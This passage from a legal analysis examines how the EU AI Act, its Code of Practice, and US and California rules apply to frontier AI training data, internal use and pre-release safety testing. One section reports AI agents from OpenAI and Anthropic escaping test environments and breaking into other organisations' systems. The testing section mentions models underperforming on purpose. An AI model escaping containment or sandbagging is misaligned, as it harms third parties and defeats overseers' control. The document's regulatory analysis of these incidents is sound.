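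The remaining objection is that Article 2(8) exempts testing and development, and a developer could describe everything it does with an unreleased model that way. Apollo Research replies that the exemption ends when internal use begins, because internal use counts as putting a system into service. This reply works only for readers who already accept that broad reading of "putting into service".

The European Commission's guidelines fall somewhere in between. They treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This would cover a model that screens job applicants in Lyon, but probably not one that only proves theorems for the company's mathematicians. A model used to build the next commercial model is harder to classify, because the company could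 call this work research, while the Commission could argue that the product would not exist without it.

Whether internal use alone triggers the Act matters mostly for models that a company keeps for itself. Pistillo points out that this is a separate question from what duties a covered model carries before its release. If the company later sells the same model in the EU, the Commission considers the months of internal use part of the model's lifecycle.

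### Agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's entered those of three organisations. According to Soares, Google reported a similar incident in September. The tests were part of the companies' own development work, which raised the question of what the research exemption covers.

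The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, had just received its powers. On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers to discuss such losses of control.

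Days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the two companies' incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), it wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

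Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. An investigation could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes his view that it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official disagreed about escapes. The official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable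 once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in Europe. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The official's position is weak as a reading of the text, and Scannell's fits the words better. Under Article 2(8), the exemption ends when a provider places a model on the market or puts a system into service, and both are ways of supplying it to somebody. An agent that breaks into a company's servers may do damage in Europe, but nobody has supplied it there.

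The Commission has a stronger case if the model was on sale in the EU, or went on sale later. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would then reach back to pretraining, and a test environment that failed to contain the model would be evidence of how well the provider had met that duty. Stanciuc relates that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The one-model rule could also help the Commission. If an agent ran on a newly post-trained version of a model that Europeans could already buy, the guidelines would treat both versions as the same model. That model would have been on the market before the test began, so the exemption would already have expired.

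All of this assumes that the Court of Justice would accept the Commission's idea of a lifecycle, which no court has yet ruled on. That idea also does not cover a model from a new pretraining run that the developer abandons after the incident. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, which is why it is poorly suited to an accident with something that is not yet a product.

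In at least one case, the Commission has nevertheless treated a reporting duty as covering an incident in testing. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after an earlier escape in May.

The AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. These powers act on sales, so they are most useful against a model the company wants to keep selling. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can respond by saying it has shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit would rather see regulators check whether companies keep their promises in the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Signatories have agreed to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Pandit suggests that regulators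 could require restrictions on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. An American company would then have to change how it runs its tests at home.

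## Rules on training data

A law can require a developer to leave certain material out of its training data, to tell the public what it used, or to take responsibility for material a model has already been trained on. Only a duty to leave material out changes the training set directly, so it is the most likely of the three to affect customers in countries that don't require it. Most existing rules on data protect authors or privacy, and far fewer are meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

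### Opting out of training

Developers copy what they train on. A crawler, the program that visits web pages and saves them, makes one copy, and the developer makes more while cleaning the text and feeding it to the model. EU copyright law normally requires permission for copying, but Article 4 of a 2019 directive makes an exception for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns and other information. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has objected, or "opted out". On the public web, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

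Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, reports that legal scholars disagree about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, thinks the text and data mining exception generally covers it (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion of 3 November 2026 does not bind the judges. According to Cornelißen's summary in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), the opinion would bar developers from taking works from obvious pirate sites or getting round technical barriers, and would require them to honour opt-outs.

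Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act gives a regulator a way to enforce those opt-outs. It requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect opt-outs. This applies to open-source models too, because the exemptions that the European Commission describes for their providers cover other duties, such as technical documentation and, for non-EU providers, appointing an EU representative. It is less clear how much compliance the article requires. Quintais asks whether a provider must comply fully, make reasonable efforts or merely have a policy, and concludes from the wording that some real compliance is necessary.

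Most websites that opt out use robots.txt, a small text file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Until recently, each AI company looked for its own instructions there. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each said they would read one shared instruction about AI training. An Anthropic employee had proposed it to an internet standards body that day. None of the three companies honoured the instruction yet when *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) described the plan. Existing robots.txt files do not count as using it. *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls* (Moon, 2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that pledged support.

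The instruction applies to particular pages and a particular purpose, regardless of country. Suppose a newspaper publisher in Lyon adds it to a site with 200,000 articles, and a developer's crawler in Virginia reads the file and skips the site. The next training set then contains none of those pages, so customers in both San Diego and Lyon get a model that has learned nothing from them. American law may not have required this. But restoring the articles for Americans alone would take an early fork, with a second training set and a second pretraining run, to add 200,000 documents to billions. In the earlier inequality, *w* is close to zero and *D* is enormous, so everyone gets the model without the articles.

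The calculation changes if thousands of large publishers opt out. Each one adds a little to *w*, but *D* stays the same because a second training run could restore all the missing pages. A developer could also add the reserved pages late in training to a copy for sale outside Europe, but that copy might still fall under the Act if the Commission treats both versions as one model.

The opt-out also protects less than the example suggests. A robots.txt file covers articles at only one address, so a copy on someone else's website may still end up in the training set. Quintais contrasts such location-based opt-outs with asset-based ones, which apply to a work wherever it appears. An opt-out added after the crawler's visit does not keep the articles out of that crawl, and it is an open question whether owners can still object between collection and training. A chatbot may also fetch the article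 live to answer a user's question. Cornelißen points out that the shared instruction does not prevent this because it covers only training.

### Does the duty follow the training abroad?

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law governs the copying that happens there. A developer that copies French newspapers onto servers in Japan therefore has to satisfy Japanese law, which is more permissive about data mining. With Recital 106, in the AI Act's preamble, EU legislators tried to stop companies from gaining an advantage in the European market by training under laxer rules elsewhere. The recital applies the duty to have a copyright policy wherever the mining takes place.

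Quintais argues that the recital cannot do this. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its data mining in Japan and then releases the model in the EU. A European copyright owner sues because the company ignored an opt-out. A European court might not have jurisdiction. If it heard the case, it would apply Japanese law to the copying, and the company would probably win. Bringing the finished model to the EU does not repeat the copying, so releasing it there does not break the EU's mining rules.

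His other objection is that a recital cannot add duties to a law. The binding text, Article 53(1)(c), requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Quintais reads that law as territorially limited, so in his view a company that trains in Japan and obeys Japanese law has complied with everything that applies to it. Meta and Google supported the research project behind his paper, although he states that he worked independently.

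Defenders of the recital reply that it describes a condition of sale, under which a developer must respect opt-outs to enter the EU market. On this view, the EU is refusing to admit a product because of how it was made, rather than applying French copyright law in Japan. It will do the same under a 2024 regulation that bans goods made with forced labour anywhere in the world.

Treating the duty as a condition of sale answers the point about territory, because such a condition does not make copying in Japan unlawful. It does not answer the point about recitals, because the condition must still appear in a binding article. The wording of Article 53(1)(c) supports both sides. A duty to comply with EU law suggests that a provider owes nothing where EU law does not apply. But the article also requires providers to identify and respect opt-outs, and the publisher in Lyon has opted out wherever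 the crawler runs. Courts may use a recital to interpret an ambiguous article, and this recital is clear. The case for enforcing the duty against foreign training therefore seems somewhat stronger than Quintais allows, though no court has decided the question.

Some scholars have suggested a compromise in which the duty applies only if the developer scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work, because large websites keep copies of their pages on servers around the world and a crawler usually fetches the nearest one. A publisher in Lyon might not know whether a crawler took its articles from Paris or from Virginia.

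Even if the duty reaches Japan, breaking it violates the AI Act but does not infringe copyright. The Commission can fine the developer, but the publisher cannot sue under the Act, only complain to the AI Office. *Like Company v Google*, the case in which Szpunar gave his opinion, may not settle the matter. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, lists training outside the EU among the questions the Court does not need to answer in the case, and he warns that some of his views on such questions are provisional.

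Developers might follow opt-outs everywhere without waiting for a ruling. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, and a company that has built such a crawler has little reason to use one that ignores robots.txt in Japan. The legal dispute matters most for companies that have not signed, or that want the reserved pages enough to test the law. Their customers will probably either all get a model trained on those pages or all get one that wasn't.

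### Publishing what went in

Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. The law firm Paul Weiss says the summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to the last adjustments. For material scraped from the web, most providers must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped, identify their crawlers and say when they collected the material. Providers must name large public datasets and link to them where a link exists. For private datasets, a provider need only say whether it licensed them from copyright owners or got them elsewhere, and which types of content they contain. It does not have to list individual works.

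The training data summary must be online by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027. OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act* states that the company publishes summaries for its general-purpose models. Writers outside the EU can use these summaries as easily as writers in the EU.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law applies to systems available to Californians, including free ones, if the developer released or substantially modified them since the start of 2022. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, the dates of collection, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law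 exempts some systems, such as those built only for security or for national defence.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and forcing it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

Disclosure puts trade secrets at risk because a summary, though it takes little work to write, is hard to confine to one jurisdiction. A developer could block the page outside California, but one reader there could copy it for everyone else, including a competitor in Beijing. If the summary reveals a valuable secret, the developer loses that secret in every market. The developer's main protection is to write as vaguely as the law permits, which also makes the summary less useful to everyone.

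Neither law requires a developer to change its training set, but having to name its largest sources may make a developer more reluctant to use a pirate library. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar regards the EU summary as one way for copyright owners to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs. The check is rough, because a publisher whose site falls outside the top 10% of domains will not be listed, whether or not the developer took its pages.

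### Data already in the weights

After training, the dispute is over whether the weights themselves contain copies of the works. If they do, storing or distributing the model can infringe copyright in a country where no training took place. Copyright owners would then have a way around the territorial problem that does not depend on Recital 106.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in England. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported it. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible could be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce the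 photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes Getty's attempt to overturn this ruling in the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

A week after the High Court's judgment, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely intact in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that a memorised text is a copy, even though it exists only as values spread across the weights. It found that the text-and-data-mining exception did not apply, because the exception allows copying to analyse a work, not to keep a permanent copy in the model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling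 was open to appeal.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had nine texts that the model reproduced nearly word for word, while the English court found that the model before it did not store the photographs at all. A model can memorise a song that appears on thousands of web pages without retaining anything recognisable from a photograph that appeared once in its training data. If both courts are right, whether a model contains a copy depends on the work, and the work's owner has to prove that it does. Owners will probably be unable to prove this for most works in a training set, so the weights are less useful than Getty hoped for bringing claims in countries where the model was not trained.

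*Like Company v Google* is the first case at the EU's highest court to raise the question of training, but its facts mostly concern a chatbot's answers. Like Company runs Hungarian news websites. In July 2023 one of them reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and a user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. Like Company said that Google had used its articles both for such answers and for training.

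Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the EU not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on those articles and because the publisher's right covers only the "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training. He concentrated on live retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches an article and uses it to write an answer. In his view, this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies the article's wording closely enough to replace the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article. If the Court follows him, Google could comply by adjusting what Gemini retrieves and writes for users in Europe, without changing its weights. The Court has begun deliberating but has given no date for its judgment.

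Privacy law raises the same problem about personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of anyone getting that data out, by extracting it directly or by asking the model questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

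Whether a model is anonymous determines what happens if its developer broke privacy law during training. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the earlier breach does not make that use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may affect the developer's right to run it. Another company should check how the developer obtained the data before deploying the model. A company in Germany may therefore have to ask about a training run in Texas, although the opinion does not require it to repeat the developer's full legal analysis.

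### What a remedy does to users elsewhere

A court that finds a breach can often choose between remedies, and its choice affects customers in other countries more than the finding does. Compensation is the easiest remedy to confine to one country. If a German court orders a developer to pay German songwriters for copying in Germany, the weights don't change and customers in Canada are unaffected. In the earlier model, this payment is part of *v*, which can affect whether the developer stays in Germany but not what it sells elsewhere.

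An output filter is nearly as easy to confine to one country. OpenAI could block the nine songs for users in Germany and leave the filter off in Canada. Quintais notes that some providers already screen outputs for copyrighted material, and that doing so may restrict lawful speech such as quotation or parody. On the Munich court's reasoning, though, a filter only blocks answers and leaves the memorised lyrics in the weights, so a developer might also have to keep those weights off German servers and serve German users from abroad. That slows responses somewhat but does not require a second model.

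If a regulator orders a company to remove a model from the regulator's country, the same weights will keep running elsewhere. An order to destroy the model removes it for everyone, provided the regulator has enough power over the company. Under the data protection board's opinion, authorities may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data, or the model itself if a narrower measure will not work and the order is proportionate. An American developer with all its weights in Texas might leave Europe and dispute the order.

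In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed in a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum had earlier offered a choice about face recognition only to users in three US states and the EU, but it had to delete the models regardless of where users lived.

Retraining is most expensive to confine to one jurisdiction when the disputed material was used in pretraining, because the developer must then fork the training run early. The Commission has been cautious about demanding retraining. Paul Weiss reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers of models on the market before August 2025 do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything if this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Frontier models also have short commercial lives, so a developer that loses a case may leave the material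 out of the training set for its next model and retire the old one on schedule. Customers everywhere then get the change several months late, and the developer does not pay for an extra training run.

### Filtering data for safety

The duties described so far have little to do with the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. Opt-outs protect authors' control over their work and their chance of selling a licence. A publisher of virology journals might opt out, which would incidentally remove dangerous papers, but it could then license the same papers to the developer. Privacy rules protect the people whose data was used in training. The public summaries serve both groups, but their lists of large web domains reveal little about whether the training data included the methods sections of papers on enhancing viruses.

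A safety rule on data would require developers to remove such material before pretraining. There is reasonable evidence that this works for some dangers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) trained language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after filtering out text about biology that could help with weapons. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats. This is valuable for open weights, because anyone who downloads a model can remove refusals added in post-training much more easily than they can restore filtered knowledge.

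The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the request, so a model that can search the web may recover some of what its developer removed. The models were also small by frontier standards, and a more capable one might work out missing steps from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Removing more biology would reduce that risk but make the model less helpful to vaccine researchers.

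Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires this kind of filtering. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. The Code of Practice lists filtering training data as one way to do so, but developers can choose other safeguards. The Act also requires providers to describe in their technical documentation how they selected and cleaned their data. This requirement lets the AI Office ask about dangerous material but does not ban any. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safeguards but lets them choose which ones to use.

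Some laws require developers to keep certain material out of training data. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so developers have to remove them from training sets whatever AI law applies. The EU also requires providers to describe their measures against illegal content, including terrorist material, in their public summary of training data. China's 2024 security standard for public generative AI services goes further. It instructs developers to sample each source before collecting from it, and to reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. The standard's list of harms mostly covers political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights, and doesn't single out weapons-related biology. Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, so people in other countries may be using models whose training data was screened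 this way.

If a legislature did require developers to filter dangerous biology out of training data, the rule would be indivisible in most cases, for the same reason that an opt-out is. A developer could still pay to train a separate model for Europe. Leaving out the publisher's articles would at least keep them out of the product sold there, but leaving out the dangerous biology would not remove the unfiltered version from other markets, and a pathogen made with its help can reach Europe.

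## Rules on safety testing and risk management

A developer that has filtered dangerous biology out of its training data still has to find out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. It does this with capability tests, which measure what the model can do for a determined user. Testers often use a version with few refusals or filters, because a skilled attacker might get past them. The results hold in every market, as they do for any test of the weights.

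Safeguard tests measure whether a particular product stops people from using those abilities. The French version of a chatbot may have a filter that the American version lacks, so the results can differ between markets even when the weights are the same.

Other rules govern the company's own procedures, such as who is responsible for risk and which findings should stop a release. These procedures are usually shared across regions because there is only one company. It could set up separate safety committees for Europe and everywhere else, but both would discuss the same model and report to the same board.

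### What the EU requires before a release

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce risks "at Union level" that may come from developing, selling or using the model (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

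Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework explaining how it assesses and limits serious risks from its models. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before launch. It then sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

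The framework has to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, including at least one that the company's models have not yet reached. In biology, a model that explains textbook material might fall in a low tier, and one that guides an amateur through making a virus in a high tier. The company decides which risks are acceptable and leaves a safety margin in case its testers missed an ability or users get round a safeguard. It promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, which depends on tiers it writes itself. A lenient company could set them high, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

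Testing begins before the model is finished. The company runs quick, often automated, tests at trigger points set in the framework, such as a certain amount of training computation. Before launch it carries out a full assessment, which must cover four dangers in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- attacks on computer systems
- loss of human control over the model
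- harmful manipulation of large numbers of people

Testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse the model, and must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most tests.

Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company cannot find anyone suitable. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists what these testers should have access to, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

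The company must send its findings to the AI Office in a Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report describes the tests and scores, gives five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval. For its most capable model, it normally has to send an update at least every six months.

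According to the European Commission (2025), the safety chapter concerns models rather than AI systems. Some of the testing still depends on the product. A company that relies on a filter to make a risk acceptable has to test whether users can get round it and consider the tools that users will connect to the model. A single Model Report can therefore contain some findings that hold worldwide and others that hold only for the product sold in Europe.

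### What Washington asks for

The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Under the order, these partners may receive the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days. PPC Land, however, describes the 30 days as coming before public release.

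The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026).

The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without statutory authority. But the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models only ten days after the order. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which gives this chronology, calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had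 reached much the same view in June.

OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). After what happened to Anthropic, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as close to a condition of release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30 days.

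The White House accord of 29 September 2026 mostly covers company procedures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor should assess them independently, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

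Each company agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, so an auditor may start work before there is a standard to audit against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

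These arrangements overlap with the Code's rules on internal responsibility. The Code presumes that a large company has allocated responsibility properly if a board committee oversees risk, suitable executives manage it, an executive outside the risk-taking business monitors it, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks the work. A company that has accepted both the Code and the accord can use one board committee for both. Its Japanese customers get a model governed by that committee, whether or not Japan requires one.

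### Reusing a test result

Suppose a developer spends $5 million measuring whether its model can break into computer networks. It can give the findings to a second government for little more than the cost of rewriting them, because both governments are asking about the same weights. The cost of extending compliance to other markets, *w* in the earlier inequality, is therefore close to zero. To give its Japanese customers an untested model, the developer would have to build a second one, and no company would pay for that to avoid a test it has already done.

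The Code also lets a company reuse results from an earlier model. A new model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it does no better than the earlier one on quick tests, apart from minor gains, and the company foresees no materially different danger. The company can then skip outside evaluation and need not publish a summary of the Model Report. The earlier model must have gone on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or have completed the full process with a report to the AI Office. If it was released after the chapter appeared, results shared only with the US government would not be enough.

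Safeguard tests are harder to reuse across languages than capability tests. A model that can plan a cyberattack in English can probably plan one in Italian, or the attacker can translate the plan. But a filter trained mostly on English may miss a dangerous request in Italian, so the developer has to test it in Italian. Manipulation depends on place as well as language, since a model's success in persuading American voters is weak evidence that it can persuade Polish voters. If the developer adds a filter or extra post-training only for Europe, it has to retest the European version.

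Secrecy can force a developer to repeat even a capability test. The American cyber benchmark is classified. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but that does not mean a developer may forward them to the EU's AI Office. The Code lets a company omit from its Model Report anything that national security law requires it to withhold, so the AI Office could receive a report with no American cyber score. The developer would still need cyber tests that it could show to European regulators. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

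Regulators may also want to test a model themselves. PPC Land reports that the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos one day before Trump signed his order. Mythos had alarmed both Washington and Brussels, and each wanted its own access. Regulators have a scientific reason to run their own tests as well as a political one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body formed by leading developers, acknowledges that outside assessors design and analyse their studies differently because they lack technical standards. Scores from different assessors may therefore not be comparable, and a regulator that relied on someone else's test might not know what it had measured. Repeating tests takes staff time and computing power, but it doesn't by itself change the model.

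### One launch under two governments

Suppose an American developer finishes post-training a new model on Monday 3 May 2027 and wants to sell it everywhere. The developer already has a framework under the Code from earlier models. Suppose also that the US government takes its full 30 days and that the stage with trusted partners lasts 12 days, as it did for GPT-5.6.

| Date | American steps | EU steps |
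|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Government gets access | Company staff and outside evaluators begin final tests |
| 28 May | Government is still testing | 20 business days of testing end |
| 2 June | Trusted partners get the model | Company is writing the Model Report |
| 11 June | Partners are still using the model | Model Report is ready |
| 14 June | Government accepts a broad launch | Company sends the report and launches |

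The American steps take 42 days and the European ones 39. The same weights can go to both sets of testers at once, so this developer launches after 42 days rather than 81, and the EU's requirements add work without delaying the launch.

Now suppose the Model Report is delayed until 2 July. The developer can launch in America and Asia on 14 June and make Europeans wait 18 days, which is about the delay Bertuzzi expects for some advanced models. If sales outside Europe bring in $10 million a day, delaying the launch everywhere would cost $180 million. Blocking European users for 18 days might cost $5 million, and the developer has no duplication cost because everyone eventually gets the same model. The developer will therefore launch elsewhere first. The AI Office can also let a company acting in good faith send an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 days later, which would reduce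 the delay to a few days.

If the US government asks for three more weeks, however, the developer will probably wait until 5 July to launch anywhere, even though its European report has been ready since 11 June. The order's 30 days come before release to any other trusted partner, wherever that partner is, and launching in France during the review would defeat its purpose. The developer could refuse, since the scheme is voluntary, but its headquarters, its staff and many of its servers are subject to American law.

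If the stage with trusted partners includes a German bank, supplying the model to it on 2 June may already count as placing the model on the EU market, and the Model Report would then be due that day. The developer could keep its original schedule by choosing only partners outside the EU, but the bank would then get the model's help in finding flaws in its own software later than its American competitors.

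The export controls of June 2026 affected more people than their wording suggested. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but the Center for American Progress reports that the public lost access altogether. A likely reason is that an online service can usually tell which country a user is in but not which passport the user holds. In the terms of the earlier model, identifying foreigners was too burdensome, so a restriction aimed at them applied to Americans as well.

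### Testing a model and acting on the result

A duty to test barely affects a developer's business outside the country that imposes it, but a duty to act on the result can affect it a great deal, depending on the action. If the evaluators in the example find on 20 May that the model helps with nerve agents, the developer could add a filter for European users, and customers elsewhere would notice nothing. If it instead changes the weights through more post-training, it will probably sell the corrected model everywhere, so all customers will have to wait for it. The American government would also have spent more than two weeks testing a version that the developer no longer intends to release.

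The Code's commitment to proceed only if risks are acceptable covers development as well as release. A duty to stop training is much harder to confine to one market than a duty to stop selling. A company can withdraw a finished model from Europe and keep selling it in Canada, but if it pauses the shared pretraining run because the risk has become unacceptable, the pause affects future customers in every market.

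The American arrangements are weaker on this point. The executive order does not specify what should happen after a bad score, and the accord requires companies to fix the problems they find but lets them choose how. California's statute requires large developers to publish their assessments but does not set a level of risk at which they must stop.

The AI Act mostly leaves testing to the provider. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) suggests that compulsory third-party tests could have more force, especially when competition pushes companies to release models quickly. It cites a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that models that don't meet high safety standards should be kept off the market or withdrawn. Whether such a rule applied abroad would depend on whether it covered only local sales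 or any release by a company within the government's jurisdiction.

A duty to test can still affect what a developer does in other jurisdictions, because the developer now knows what the tests found. A company that has told EU regulators its model can help people make nerve agents would struggle to defend selling the same model in Canada without fixing the problem. If someone in Canada used the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would ask for the company's report as evidence that it knew of the risk.

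### Has one country's rule changed testing elsewhere?

There is little evidence that a developer has changed its worldwide testing because of one jurisdiction's rule. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so a company that runs the same tests for all markets may be continuing what it already did. Better evidence would be a framework or a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) that cited Article 55 as the reason for a new test and showed that the test was also run on models sold outside Europe.

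Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, sees Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of the staged access that the Code recommends. But Anthropic said it restricted the release to reduce the risk of criminal misuse and give defenders time to adapt, and it might well have done the same without the Code.

The law firm Slaughter and May describes a clearer case of one jurisdiction's rule spreading beyond its borders, though it does not involve testing. Anthropic now puts a hidden statistical mark in the text its models write for users worldwide, and it explicitly linked this to the AI Act. But the firm thinks Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the heavy computing cost of running different models in different regions.

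The best example of a government's safety review affecting customers in other countries is a US case reported by Fortune, in which the government restricted Mythos and Fable in June and then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again. Foreign customers had to wait for work that the US government wanted. The cause was an export restriction on those two models, not a general rule about how developers must test.

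## Rules on securing model weights

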